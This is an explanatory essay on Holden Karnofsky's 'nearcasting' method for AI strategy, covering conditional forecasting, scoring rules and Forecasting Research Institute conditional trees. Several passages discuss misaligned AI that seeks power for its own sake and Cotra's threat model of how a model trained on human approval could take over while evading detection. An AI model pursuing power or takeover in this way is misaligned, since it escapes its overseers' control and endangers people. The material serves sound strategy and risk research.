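# Nearcasting and scenario forecasting for transformative AI

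## Karnofsky's question and the terms it needs

AI strategy nearcasting is a method of planning for transformative artificial intelligence, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A nearcaster supposes that such AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one, and asks what AI companies, governments and researchers should do. Holden Karnofsky proposed the method in August 2022, when he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation. Two related methods are written scenarios that follow the development of AI step by step, and games in which people play governments or companies through an imagined crisis. All three differ from the more familiar practice of forecasting when AI of a given power will arrive.

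Karnofsky came to nearcasting through his job giving away money. Ezra Klein remarked in The New York Times' *Transcript Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* that someone doing this has to be practical even about questions that sound odd when spoken aloud. Karnofsky's question was how to help the development of advanced AI go well. He thought this development might make this century the most important in human history, but he wrote in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022) that, with a few exceptions, he found it hard to say what anyone should do about it. Many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. The questions that might decide between the theories, such as how serious the threat of a world run by misaligned AI is, are hard to assess when such AI may be an unknown number of decades away.

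### Caution and competition

Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century* (2021) sets out two such theories, which he calls frames.

In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing powerful AI too fast. Of the ways the transition could go, Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst, because systems with objectives of their own push humanity aside. He considers "adversarial technological maturity" slightly better. In that outcome, rival countries or coalitions, each with AI that can copy itself without limit, race to expand or go to war. He ranks a world where governments negotiate the terms in advance above that, and a world where every irreversible step waits until people have had time to decide what they want as the best. Someone who accepts this ranking will try to build trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, the international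 conference that works to reduce the risk of military conflict. They will also discourage governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research".

The "competition" frame focuses on who develops the decisive technology first. If it appears in one country, that country's government and the people who run the leading companies may make many of the crucial decisions about what follows. Someone who thinks this way will want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, and may want to speed up a company whose leaders seem wise.

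In the competition frame, a grant to such a company puts the technology into better hands, but in the caution frame it adds a competitor to a race that ought to slow down. Karnofsky described this trade-off in an appendix to *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). Most of what one can do to get AI into the right hands also risks speeding up its development. But calling for caution has a drawback too, because careful people are more likely to listen and may then lose the race to people who don't.

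Karnofsky admitted that the frames are simplifications. A person who fears haste above all might still want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later. He put serious weight on both frames, though he expected most people to overrate competition. He reasoned that people find helping the good guys beat the bad guys more stirring than avoiding an impersonal disaster, that they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are, and that speeding up somebody's AI development is lucrative.

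The answer depends largely on how hard it is to build powerful AI that does what its developers intend. Rushing is the main danger if this is very hard, while who builds it first matters more if it is easy. Experts disagreed too widely to give Karnofsky much help. He cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that such failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, others above 95%, and the rest almost everywhere in between. This disagreement matters to a funder because Karnofsky thought that good arguments for the "very hard" answer would justify spending heavily on persuasion and international coordination, and that good arguments against it would justify spending heavily on speeding up AI development in particular places.

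He did list some things worth doing in either case, including technical research on AI safety and research on the strategic questions. Nearcasting is an attempt to do the strategic research.

### Transformative AI, PASTA, alignment, takeoff

Most of Karnofsky's vocabulary also dates from 2021. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) he describes transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". His examples of events on that scale are the Agricultural Revolution and, most recently, the Industrial Revolution. The definition specifies the AI's effects, but not how it works or whether it is one system or thousands. One reader of the 2021 posts complained that the definition is vague. For forecasting, the complaint seems right, because two people who had bet on the date could argue for years about whether transformative AI had arrived.

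Karnofsky mostly reasons, though, about one kind of transformative AI, which he defines more precisely. He calls it PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It is a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He preferred this term to "artificial general intelligence" because that phrase had picked up unwanted associations, and because something narrower than a general intelligence would be enough to transform the world.

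It would be enough because of a feedback loop. The supply of human minds now limits the pace of invention, and that supply grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves. If they were merely as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, their ideas would lead to more systems, which would produce more ideas. The computers of 2021 contributed to research but did not set off this loop, because people still had to do part of the work, and that part limited the overall speed.

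Karnofsky also sketches how developers might get there. He imagines an AI playing a game whose moves include downloading scientific papers, taking notes and designing experiments. A panel of human judges rates how far each move advances science, and training makes the system favour moves that score well. He calls this version wildly impractical and expects a more piecemeal approach, in which different AIs learn different jobs, some judge the others' papers, and "manager" AIs allocate the work. The sketch matters for nearcasting because it relies on roughly the machine learning methods already in use when he wrote it.

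The alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI system pursue what its developers intend. Training by trial and error selects for results, and developers learn very little about how the system gets them. Suppose a PASTA system earns a good rating whenever it gains control of more electric power, simply because advancing technology often brings more power. The system might come to seek electric power for its own sake. Seeking power and advancing technology would look alike in training, and Karnofsky worries that nobody would notice the difference until the system was quite powerful. An AI that has gone wrong in this way is called misaligned.

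Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a given AI capability arrives. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated more than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Takeoff speed is separate from arrival date, so transformative AI could arrive late and still take off in weeks. Kokotajlo (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, still lists timelines and takeoff speeds as two things to estimate.

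### The definition and the election nowcast

Karnofsky defines AI strategy nearcasting as trying to answer "key strategic questions about transformative AI" while assuming that the main events, such as the AI's development, happen "in a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's".

A nearcast is an answer to a strategic question that assumes one enormous change while the rest of the world stays roughly the same, including its governments, its AI companies and what the public understands about AI.

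Karnofsky took the name "nearcasting" from nowcasting. FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its election forecasts, ran a "Now-Cast" that projected who would win an election held that same day. This is easier than projecting who will win on the real election day, because the analyst can ignore any scandal, recession or debate that might happen before then. Karnofsky thought it was "a bit much" to imagine transformative AI literally today, but worth imagining it in a world fairly similar to today's.

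Nearcasting assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world similar to today's, which need not mean that it arrives soon. Karnofsky does give the example that it arrives soon and developers build it with "methods like what AI labs focus on today", but he says in the same sentence that this is only one version of the assumption. If AI research stalled for fifteen years while politics and industry changed little, transformative AI at the end of the stall would still fit the definition tolerably well. It would fit poorly if a military laboratory built it in secret next year with some unfamiliar technique. In practice, the world of the near future is usually similar to today's, which is part of Karnofsky's case for starting there, but someone who expects transformative AI only in 2060 can write a nearcast without contradicting themselves.

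### Where the idea came from

Karnofsky had been considering related ideas for at least six months. On 24 February 2022 he posted *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, which says that a shortage of good research was holding back progress on the cause he ranked highest, and that well-argued best guesses on a handful of questions would let funders like him spend much more money well. 80,000 Hours announced the new list that month in a note on *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*.

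One of the questions was how difficult people should expect alignment to be. Karnofsky suggested several ways to approach it, including an "anytime alignment" perspective. The researcher imagines that it has suddenly become clear that someone could develop transformative AI within a few months using today's techniques, which Karnofsky considered imaginable but perhaps not likely. The researcher then writes down the exact practices the developers should follow: which helpful task to train the AI to do (perhaps a specific kind of safety research), which small "sandbox" experiments to run before the full training, what behaviour to wait for before going on, and how to limit the AI's activities during the broader training that follows. Finally, the researcher estimates the probability of catastrophe if the developers follow the plan, shows the plan and the estimate to other people, and tries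 to draw out their reasons for disagreeing.

This exercise already contains most of nearcasting, including the same supposition and the focus on what somebody would concretely do. In August, Karnofsky broadened the scope to "key strategic questions", which cover a good deal more than alignment. Even that has a precedent in the February list, which includes a question about how an AI company or a government should handle various hypothetical situations as it nears transformative AI, and what this implies for its conduct today. The list also hints at why he wanted an alternative to ordinary forecasting. He was enthusiastic about forecasting in the abstract, but found it hard to apply to any of the questions about the future that he cared about most. On 29 August 2022, four days after introducing nearcasting, he published a long attempt at the alignment question, assuming transformative AI comes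 very soon.

The series also builds on an analysis of how AI systems might take over, published earlier in 2022 by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky directed readers to it before they read more of his own work. He said earlier writing on alignment had mostly discussed abstract problems that any AI would present, such as how hard it is to formalise the values people care about most. Cotra, by contrast, went step by step through how a powerful AI might be developed with existing methods. In her scenario, developers train a model on a very wide range of tasks and reward it when people approve of what it does. She explains how this could lead to a takeover and why the most obvious ways of detecting or preventing it would probably fail. Karnofsky regards her analysis as nearcasting, although it predates the term, and he borrowed from it Magma, the imaginary AI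 company whose decisions his own nearcasts follow.

### The quarrel over the name

One reader who commented on the August post thought the word "nearcasting" felt "pretty fake". The reader argued that nowcasting deserves its name because the people who do it, in election analysis and meteorology, have a record of successful forecasts and find out reasonably soon when they are wrong. The reader thought it sensible to extend a proven technique a little, but saw Karnofsky's exercise as a different kind of analysis with poor feedback. On this view, a name that sounds like forecasting gives the exercise undeserved credibility, particularly if later posts use the word without explaining it. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead, but conceded that this was not perfect either.

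Much of the complaint is fair. An election nowcast uses polls of actual voters to estimate a probability, and the eventual election gives the analyst some evidence of whether the method works. A nearcast uses a supposition to produce advice, and if transformative AI arrives in a world quite unlike today's, we will learn little about whether that advice was sound. Karnofsky never claimed otherwise, and he wrote in the same post that he did not consider even repeated nearcasting a good feedback loop. He compared the two only because both hold present conditions fixed to remove one layer of uncertainty. The comparison holds on that point, but the name makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that a nearcast is as reliable as a good election model.

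The first half of the substitute is the more accurate label. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, describes scenario planning as a group of methods for evaluating strategies where uncertainty dominates, and recommends it to people working on AI governance as a complement to forecasting. Karnofsky's work belongs somewhere in that group, although he begins with one future and scenario planners usually compare several. The second half is worse than what it replaces, because "absent radical transformations" fits only the run-up to the scenario's main event, which is itself the most radical transformation in centuries.

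*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) still uses Karnofsky's term, listing nearcasting among ten approaches to AI strategy. It quotes his definition and turns it into a series of questions. What would a near future in which someone could develop powerful AI look like? What should our goals be in that world, which important actions could the relevant actors take, and what facts make those actions possible? How should we expect the real world to differ from the imagined one, and how do the differences change the goals and the available interventions? Stein-Perlman thought the method useful partly for "predicting relevant events concretely", which shifts from supposing a scenario to forecasting one, as the name encourages. His questions about how reality will differ are a reasonable guard against this shift if the nearcaster answers them.

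## How a conditional scenario differs from a forecast of dates

People can mistake a supposition about the future for a prediction because the same sentence can express either. "A company builds transformative AI in 2028 and a rival catches up within a year" could be a forecast, a supposition followed by an inference, or two events in a story. Some simple notation distinguishes these meanings.

Let T be the date transformative AI arrives. A timeline forecast is a curve, P(T ≤ t), that gives the probability of arrival by each date t. Karnofsky's 2021 estimates for 2036, 2060 and 2100 are three points on such a curve. The curve never falls, and it can level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks transformative AI may never come. It does not describe the state of the world at the time of arrival.

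A conditional forecast is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, which equals P(X and Y) divided by P(X). To estimate it, a forecaster considers only the futures in which X is true and asks how often Y is also true. For example, X might be "transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's", and Y might be "a rival company has it too within a year".

A scenario is a conjunction of claims, A₁ and A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, one for each event or circumstance in the story. Its probability is the product

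P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

with one factor for every detail. The author of a scenario may or may not put a number on it.

### What a nearcaster leaves open

A nearcaster assumes a condition X and looks for the action with the best expected outcome given X. The probability of X doesn't enter that calculation, so someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will arrive soon and someone who thinks the chance is 2% can agree on every line of a nearcast.

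A late arrival does not refute a conditional scenario. If transformative AI first appears in 2055, in a world very different from that of 2022, then the scenario's condition has failed, and the nearcaster's advice applied only if it held. The work may still have been a poor use of time. Suppose that preparing a plan takes one unit of effort and that having it is worth ten units if the condition holds. The plan is worth preparing only if the probability of the condition is above 10%, and a nearcaster who never estimates that probability cannot know whether it is.

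To get from a conditional risk to an overall one, we need the probability of the condition and also the risk when the condition fails:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X).

Suppose the probability of near arrival is 0.3, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.4 if arrival is near and 0.15 otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.12 + 0.105 = 0.225. The nearcaster's 40% is the risk if arrival is near, so anyone who repeats it as the overall risk from AI gives nearly double the correct figure. For the same reason, the 40% could still be right even if near arrival is only 30% likely.

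Some real forecasts are also conditional. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events and are scored for accuracy. One group of its questions, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), covers the probability of existential catastrophe if AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives in various periods. In late 2025 the forecast probability of catastrophe was 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century.

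Suppose two people accept all four figures and both expect AGI before 2100. One spreads her probability over the four periods as 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the other as 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%. Her estimate of the overall risk is then about 39%, and his is about 22%. They disagree only about dates, but they could mistake this for a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

### What each detail costs

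A story with ten details, each 80% likely given those before it, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such details, the probability is about 1%. If each of the twenty is 95% likely instead, the probability is about 36%.

A scenario's probability depends on how likely each detail is given those before it. If ten details are each 80% likely on their own, the whole story could have any probability from zero, if they can't all happen together, to 80%, if they always do, as they might if all were consequences of one event. A careful author makes each step follow naturally from the last, which keeps the conditional probabilities high. Even so, adding a detail can never make a story more probable, though a vivid one may make it feel more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

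A story can also be the most likely one and still be a bad guide to what will happen. Suppose the ten details are independent and each has an 80% chance of coming true. The most likely single outcome is that all ten come true, because any other combination replaces at least one 80% chance with a 20% chance. But the most likely number of true details is eight, and we should expect about two surprises without knowing which. An author who picks the most likely option at every step therefore describes a future with no surprises, which is unlikely.

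A detailed scenario can still be useful if it is improbable, because every fully described future is improbable, including the one that will actually happen. Its usefulness depends on how many of the details a conclusion relies on. If a scenario has twenty details but its advice depends on only three of them, and those three are jointly 51% likely, then the relevant probability is 51%, however unlikely the other seventeen are. Karnofsky makes a similar point with the weather. We can reasonably predict that the world will get warmer over the coming decades, though we can't say whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He admits that it takes judgement to tell which parts of an AI scenario are predictable in this way, and he doesn't claim to have a method for it.

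### The most likely date is not the middle estimate

Dates also cause confusion, because a scenario's author must choose when the story happens, and a probability distribution over dates has several candidates for "the" expected date. The mode is the most likely date, the median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, and the mean is the probability-weighted average of all possible dates. The three coincide in a symmetrical distribution with a single peak, but distributions over waiting times are rarely symmetrical, because a technology can arrive very late but can't arrive before today.

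The lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, has this lopsided shape. If its median is m years and its spread parameter is σ, its mode is m × e^(−σ²) and its mean is m × e^(σ²/2). With a median of 4 years and σ = 1, the mode is 4/e, or about 1.5 years, and the mean is 4 × √e, or about 6.6 years. A forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully answer "in a year and a half", "in four years" or "in six and a half years", depending on whether they report the mode, the median or the mean.

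On the same numbers, the probability that the technology has arrived by the modal date is only 16%, so the forecaster thought it 84% likely that the date would pass without it. When the date does pass, they should still update a little. If we cut off the part of the curve that has passed and rescale the rest, the median moves from 4.0 years after the start to about 4.9. The forecaster will announce a later median without having changed their mind about anything, and some of their audience will accuse them of moving the goalposts.

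Another problem with the mean waiting time is that it is infinite if there is any chance that the technology never arrives. The median is still finite as long as that chance is below half, and it is the safest single figure to quote.

Scenario writers have good reason to set a story at the mode, the most likely date, because the same story set at any other date is less probable. They need to tell readers that they have done so. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

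### Discovery and insertion

There are two possible reasons why the Metaculus risk figures fall from 50% to 15% as transformative AI arrives later. Early arrival leaves people less time to prepare, which is bad whatever caused it. Early arrival would also be evidence that transformative AI was easier to build than many people thought, and AI that is easy to build may be dangerous for other reasons, for instance because many groups can build it.

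Whether that evidence belongs in a nearcast depends on how we read "if it arrives in a world like today's". The phrase could describe a discovery, in which we learn that transformative AI has arrived in such a world and revise our other beliefs to fit. It could also describe an insertion, in which we imagine transformative AI placed into today's world and keep our other beliefs, including those about how hard it was to build. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for discovery and P(Y | do(X)) for insertion, where "do" marks a change made from outside.

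To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that Magma, Karnofsky's imaginary AI company, has just built transformative AI and wants to test it for a year before using it. Magma needs to know whether a rival will have the same technology within that year.

Suppose present evidence leaves us evenly split on whether transformative AI is easy or hard to build. The chance that it arrives soon is 50% if it is easy and 10% if it is hard, which makes 30% overall. The chance that a rival follows within a year is 90% if it is easy and 30% if it is hard.

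- On the discovery reading, near arrival counts in favour of "easy". The probability of "easy" rises from 50% to 0.25/0.30, about 83%, and the probability that a rival follows is 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.3, or 80%.
- On the insertion reading, "easy" stays at 50%, and the probability that a rival follows is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%.

Magma therefore has either a one-in-five or a two-in-five chance of finishing its tests before a rival catches up. A plan that relies on a year of testing might be sensible at the higher probability and reckless at the lower. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks as the two hypotheses make more similar predictions about either near arrival or the rival, and it disappears if they agree on either one.

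Karnofsky's wording mostly supports reading the premise as a discovery that transformative AI is close. He assumes that the key events "will happen" in a world like today's, and in his example AI companies develop the AI by methods like their present ones. The AI therefore has a history from which we can draw conclusions. He infers that a fast takeoff is coming because he assumes that transformative AI is close and that the world has barely changed. He also remarks that worlds where transformative AI arrives sooner probably have faster takeoffs in general. Someone who merely imagined the AI inserted into the present could not make either inference.

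The name "nearcasting" suggests the opposite, though. When FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election held today, it purely inserted the election into the present, and readers weren't meant to ask why it was being held early. Readers who take the comparison with nowcasting literally will assume that nearcasting works the same way.

A nearcaster's third option is to stipulate an answer. Karnofsky supposes that Magma can delay deployment by somewhere between six months and two years without a competitor deploying something similar but less safe. Adding this claim to X removes Magma's problem about the rival and makes the nearcast easier to reason about, but the nearcast then applies to fewer possible worlds.

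A consistent nearcaster needs both readings. We treat the arrival of AI (X) as a discovery because it is something we learn, but Magma chooses the action a, so we want to know what that action would cause. Companies that test for a year may also be careful in many other ways, so their good record would overstate how much a year of testing helps a careless company. The nearcaster should therefore estimate P(Y | X, do(a)), the probability of outcome Y if AI arrives as described and Magma is made to take action a.

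### How to score a claim about a condition

Forecasters earn trust by making predictions that turn out right. A conditional forecast can do this only if its condition comes true.

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format that links a "parent" question to a "child" question. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one for each answer to the parent. In the worked example, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, falls below $1 trillion by 2025. The Metaculus community gave the child a 56% probability if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. If Bing misses 5% and Alphabet falls below $1 trillion anyway, Metaculus scores the 44% as an ordinary forecast of something that happened and annuls the 56%, so nobody earns anything for it.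 Metaculus uses "ambiguous" for questions that can't be settled because the facts are too unclear, whereas a question can be annulled when the facts are clear but its condition wasn't met.

The score has to reward honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule that awards forecasters points equal to the probability they assigned to whatever happened. If you believe something is 80% likely, you can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for saying 80% and 0.8 points for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a "proper" rule, you do best, on average, by reporting what you believe. Squared error is an example, with a penalty equal to the square of the gap between your probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With the same 80% belief, your average penalty is 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%.

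Annulling a conditional forecast when its condition fails keeps a proper scoring rule proper, provided that the forecaster can't influence the condition. The expected score is P(X) times the expected score given X, so the best report is still P(Y | X). But the less likely X is, the less a careful estimate improves the expected score. If the condition has a 2% chance, careful and careless estimates alike go unscored 98% of the time. Nearcasts get little feedback for this reason. For example, one branch of the Metaculus questions on AGI risk was conditional on AGI arriving before 2025, and the forecast on it stood at 50%. AGI didn't arrive in time, so that forecast can never be tested. If AGI had arrived and catastrophe had followed, there might have been nobody left to score it.

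Scoring also tests only the discovery reading. When we observe X, it came about for some reason, so observing it also gives us evidence about that reason. Metaculus accepts this, and suggests that a good conditional pair may link a cause with its effect or two events that some other factor drives. To score an insertion, someone would have to bring X about at random, which is possible for a new drug but not for transformative AI.

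Forecasters can at least practise on conditions that settle quickly. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024. Each week it had a new conditional question, and forecasters made one prediction for if the condition was met and another for if it wasn't. A good record there would be some evidence of skill at conditional reasoning, but weaker evidence of skill on questions that take decades to settle.

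Stories are even harder to score, because a grader must first draw claims from them, each with a date and a threshold. In *AI 2027*, for example, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the leading company's rivals trailing it by three to nine months. To test this, a grader must decide which real company counts as the leader, by which measure, and on what date. Two graders could reasonably choose differently and reach different verdicts.

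The grader must also decide how to score the events that follow a scenario's first failed prediction. Suppose the third of ten events doesn't happen, and the fourth was likely only if it did. A strict grader would void everything after the first failure, and with ten steps at 80% each would score about four and a half of them on average. A grader who scored all ten would hold the author to claims based on a premise that turned out false. Authors can reduce this problem by publishing the individual propositions with their probabilities and noting which ones depend on which.

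### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also combine many conditional forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked which events of the next few decades would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

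A conditional tree starts from today's estimate of the final outcome. Each node is a possible event with its probability, and the estimate changes depending on whether the event happens. The tree is therefore a small set of scenarios with every probability filled in, including the P(X) that a nearcaster leaves out. The links needn't be causal, and the interviewers didn't ask whether they were.

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question. The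 researchers used these judgements, and rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each short-listed question. Eleven experts worried about AI answered three or six questions each.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated a value of information. Write U for extinction and c for the event in question. The value is

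P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c),

where D(c) is the distance between the forecaster's probability of U after learning that c happened and their probability beforehand. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind a lot. The researchers express the result as a percentage of the most that any question could achieve, so that 100% would mean that the answer settles the matter.

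One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or accessing their money. If that happened, the forecaster would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. The event therefore accounted for half of the forecaster's total risk, since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%. On the measure, the question scored 25% of the maximum for this person. It averaged 3.55% for the whole group, the highest score of any question about 2030, mostly because of this one respondent. Three of the others wouldn't have changed their estimate at all.

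The main comparison was with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

| Questions from the interviews | Score | Popular questions from the websites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response achieves little (by 2050) | 6.34% | An effort to align superhuman AI succeeds | 0.28% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money (by 2030) | 3.55% | An AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | 0.27% |
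| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | Machine intelligence matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible (by 2030) | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is encouraging but rather fragile, because only seven or eight people supplied the ratings and no difference between individual short-listed questions was significant. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because the websites' users choose questions that interest them and nobody selects them for how informative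 they are about extinction.

On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at about 17%. The most informative question for the experts was whether by 2070 there would still be no AGI that passes tests of alignment. It scored 14.7% for them and 0.4% for the superforecasters, and a "yes" made the superforecasters less worried on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these forecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind, which is the discovery reading of the condition. Someone who instead imagined inserting an unaligned AGI into 2070 would have become more worried. Every superforecaster in the study was a sceptic and every expert rater was worried, so we can't tell from the data whether the disagreement comes from forecasting skill, professional background or prior opinion.

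The same ambiguity came up when the study appeared. The worried experts thought extinction much more likely if AI systems had shut people out of voting or their bank accounts by 2030 than if they hadn't. This surprised one reader, because such a warning would reveal that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. The reader couldn't see why the experts were so sure that the bad news would outweigh the good effect. The Forecasting Research Institute answered that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that they may have doubted whether this kind of warning would provoke a useful response. In another of its projects, with many of the same people, the worried group thought that a series of escalating disasters would lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. A single conditional probability combines what an event reveals with what it causes, and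 nobody can separate the two from the number alone.

Seven of the superforecasters also built a full tree. The researchers took four of the best questions and listed all sixteen combinations of yes and no answers. Each forecaster gave every combination a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%, and estimated the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. The average forecaster's risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. In a simplified version with two of the events, feasible pathogens and mass deaths caused by AI, there is a 2.8% probability that both happen, in which case the risk rises from 0.94% to 6.2%.

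The group's average had risen to that starting point of 0.94% from 0.25% some months earlier. Two forecasters had raised their estimates about fourfold, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't say whether news from those months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios caused the increases.

People found the task hard, and many of their first answers were incoherent because P(c) × P(U | c) was larger than P(U). Someone who puts extinction at 1%, an event at 50% and extinction after that event at 5% makes this mistake, because that one path already contributes 2.5%. The survey software caught such answers and prompted people to revise them, but a coherent set of numbers can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people are accurate at conditional forecasting, and that there is little evidence that any judgemental forecasts are accurate over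 such long periods. The first questions settle in 2030, when the researchers could check whether participants change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened ten of the questions to the public, with an end date in 2100.

Trees are best suited to finding good conditions. A nearcaster choosing the next supposition to work from could reasonably pick one that scores well, since high-scoring events are those that people consider both fairly likely and important. A tree won't produce the plan, because its nodes are events rather than actions people could take.

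### Hard cases

Much writing about the future of AI mixes forecasting with nearcasting, so it helps to ask which claims the author is committed to and what evidence would count against them.

| Kind of work | What the author claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline forecast | P(T ≤ t) is high for some early date t | The date passes and the AI has not arrived |
| Nearcast | Action a is best, given X | X comes true and a does badly, or the reasoning from X to a has a hole in it |
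| Worst-case plan | Action a limits the damage if X happens, and X is bad enough to justify the cost | a fails under X, or X is too remote to be worth the cost |
| Threat model | A path from X to serious harm exists, and its probability is not negligible | Some step on the path is impossible, or something reliably blocks it |
| Modal story | No other story in equal detail is more likely | A rival story in equal detail deserves a higher probability |
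| Recommended plan | People should do a, and they could | The plan would not work, a better one is available, or nobody could carry it out |

A short-timeline forecast is easy to mistake for a nearcast because the same people often write both. The statement "AGI will probably be here by 2029, so companies should agree on safety tests now" combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with advice for a world where it arrives among companies like today's. If 2029 passes without AGI, that counts against the forecast but doesn't change how good the advice is for that world.

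Karnofsky chose the condition for his nearcast because it resembles the present, not because it is the worst case. In the scenario, a company called Magma is about to build something that might end in disaster, and it has very little time to act. But Karnofsky expects the real transition to be somewhat slower than this, and he gives Magma a lead of months over its competitors, which a worst-case plan would not include.

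Cotra's takeover analysis is both a threat model and a nearcast because it describes a path to harm that starts from a world like today's. Her conclusion applies if no one takes specific measures to prevent a takeover. If developers read her analysis, take such measures and nothing bad happens, that wouldn't prove her wrong.

*AI 2027* is a modal story for most of its length. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and one of many possible futures, and they say they are aiming for predictive accuracy, not recommending anything. But they wrote two endings, the darker one first and then a more hopeful one that follows from roughly the same premises. Because they chose the second ending for its hopefulness, it is a scenario in the ordinary sense, and we shouldn't read their "best guess" as covering it.

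A low probability matters least for a recommended plan. If governments ignore a proposed treaty, its author hasn't made a failed prediction. The author is still committed to the claim that things would go better if governments signed, and the insertion reading is the right one for that claim. Governments that sign a strict treaty on AI were probably worried already and would have been careful without it. The chance of a good outcome given that they sign is therefore higher than the chance if reluctant governments were persuaded to sign, and a campaigner who quotes the higher figure is overselling the plan.

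## The argument for starting from a world like today's

A nearcast has to assume what the world is like when transformative AI arrives, and Karnofsky gives four reasons for assuming it is much like today's. This case is the easiest to picture concretely. It gives us a baseline for asking what would be different if transformative AI came later. Preparation matters most if the AI comes early. And people can repeat the exercise as the world changes and learn from how their answers change. Karnofsky calls all of these benefits speculative. Most of the dispute has been about the claim about preparation.

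### The near case is easy to picture

Karnofsky finds it easier to think about a few high-stakes decisions than about many small ones. In his scenario, Magma is about to have a very powerful AI system and must decide whether to deploy it. In a more gradual world, a company might be deciding for the twentieth time that year whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. He would rather work out Magma's decision first and then generalise from it.

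A near-term scenario is easier to describe in detail. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Broad timelines* (2026) that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the US president, the leading AI companies and the main technologies would probably be the ones we have now. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections, and the technology may be unfamiliar too, given that large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

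But being easy to picture doesn't make a scenario more likely. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that worlds like Karnofsky's get too much attention partly because they are easy to visualise. Karnofsky is open about choosing his scenario this way. When he writes in a nearcast that the alignment problem is difficult, he means that it is difficult in his "most easily-accessible picture" of how things would go. A better reason to start from a familiar world is that a month spent on it should produce a more specific plan than a month spent on a world we have to invent.

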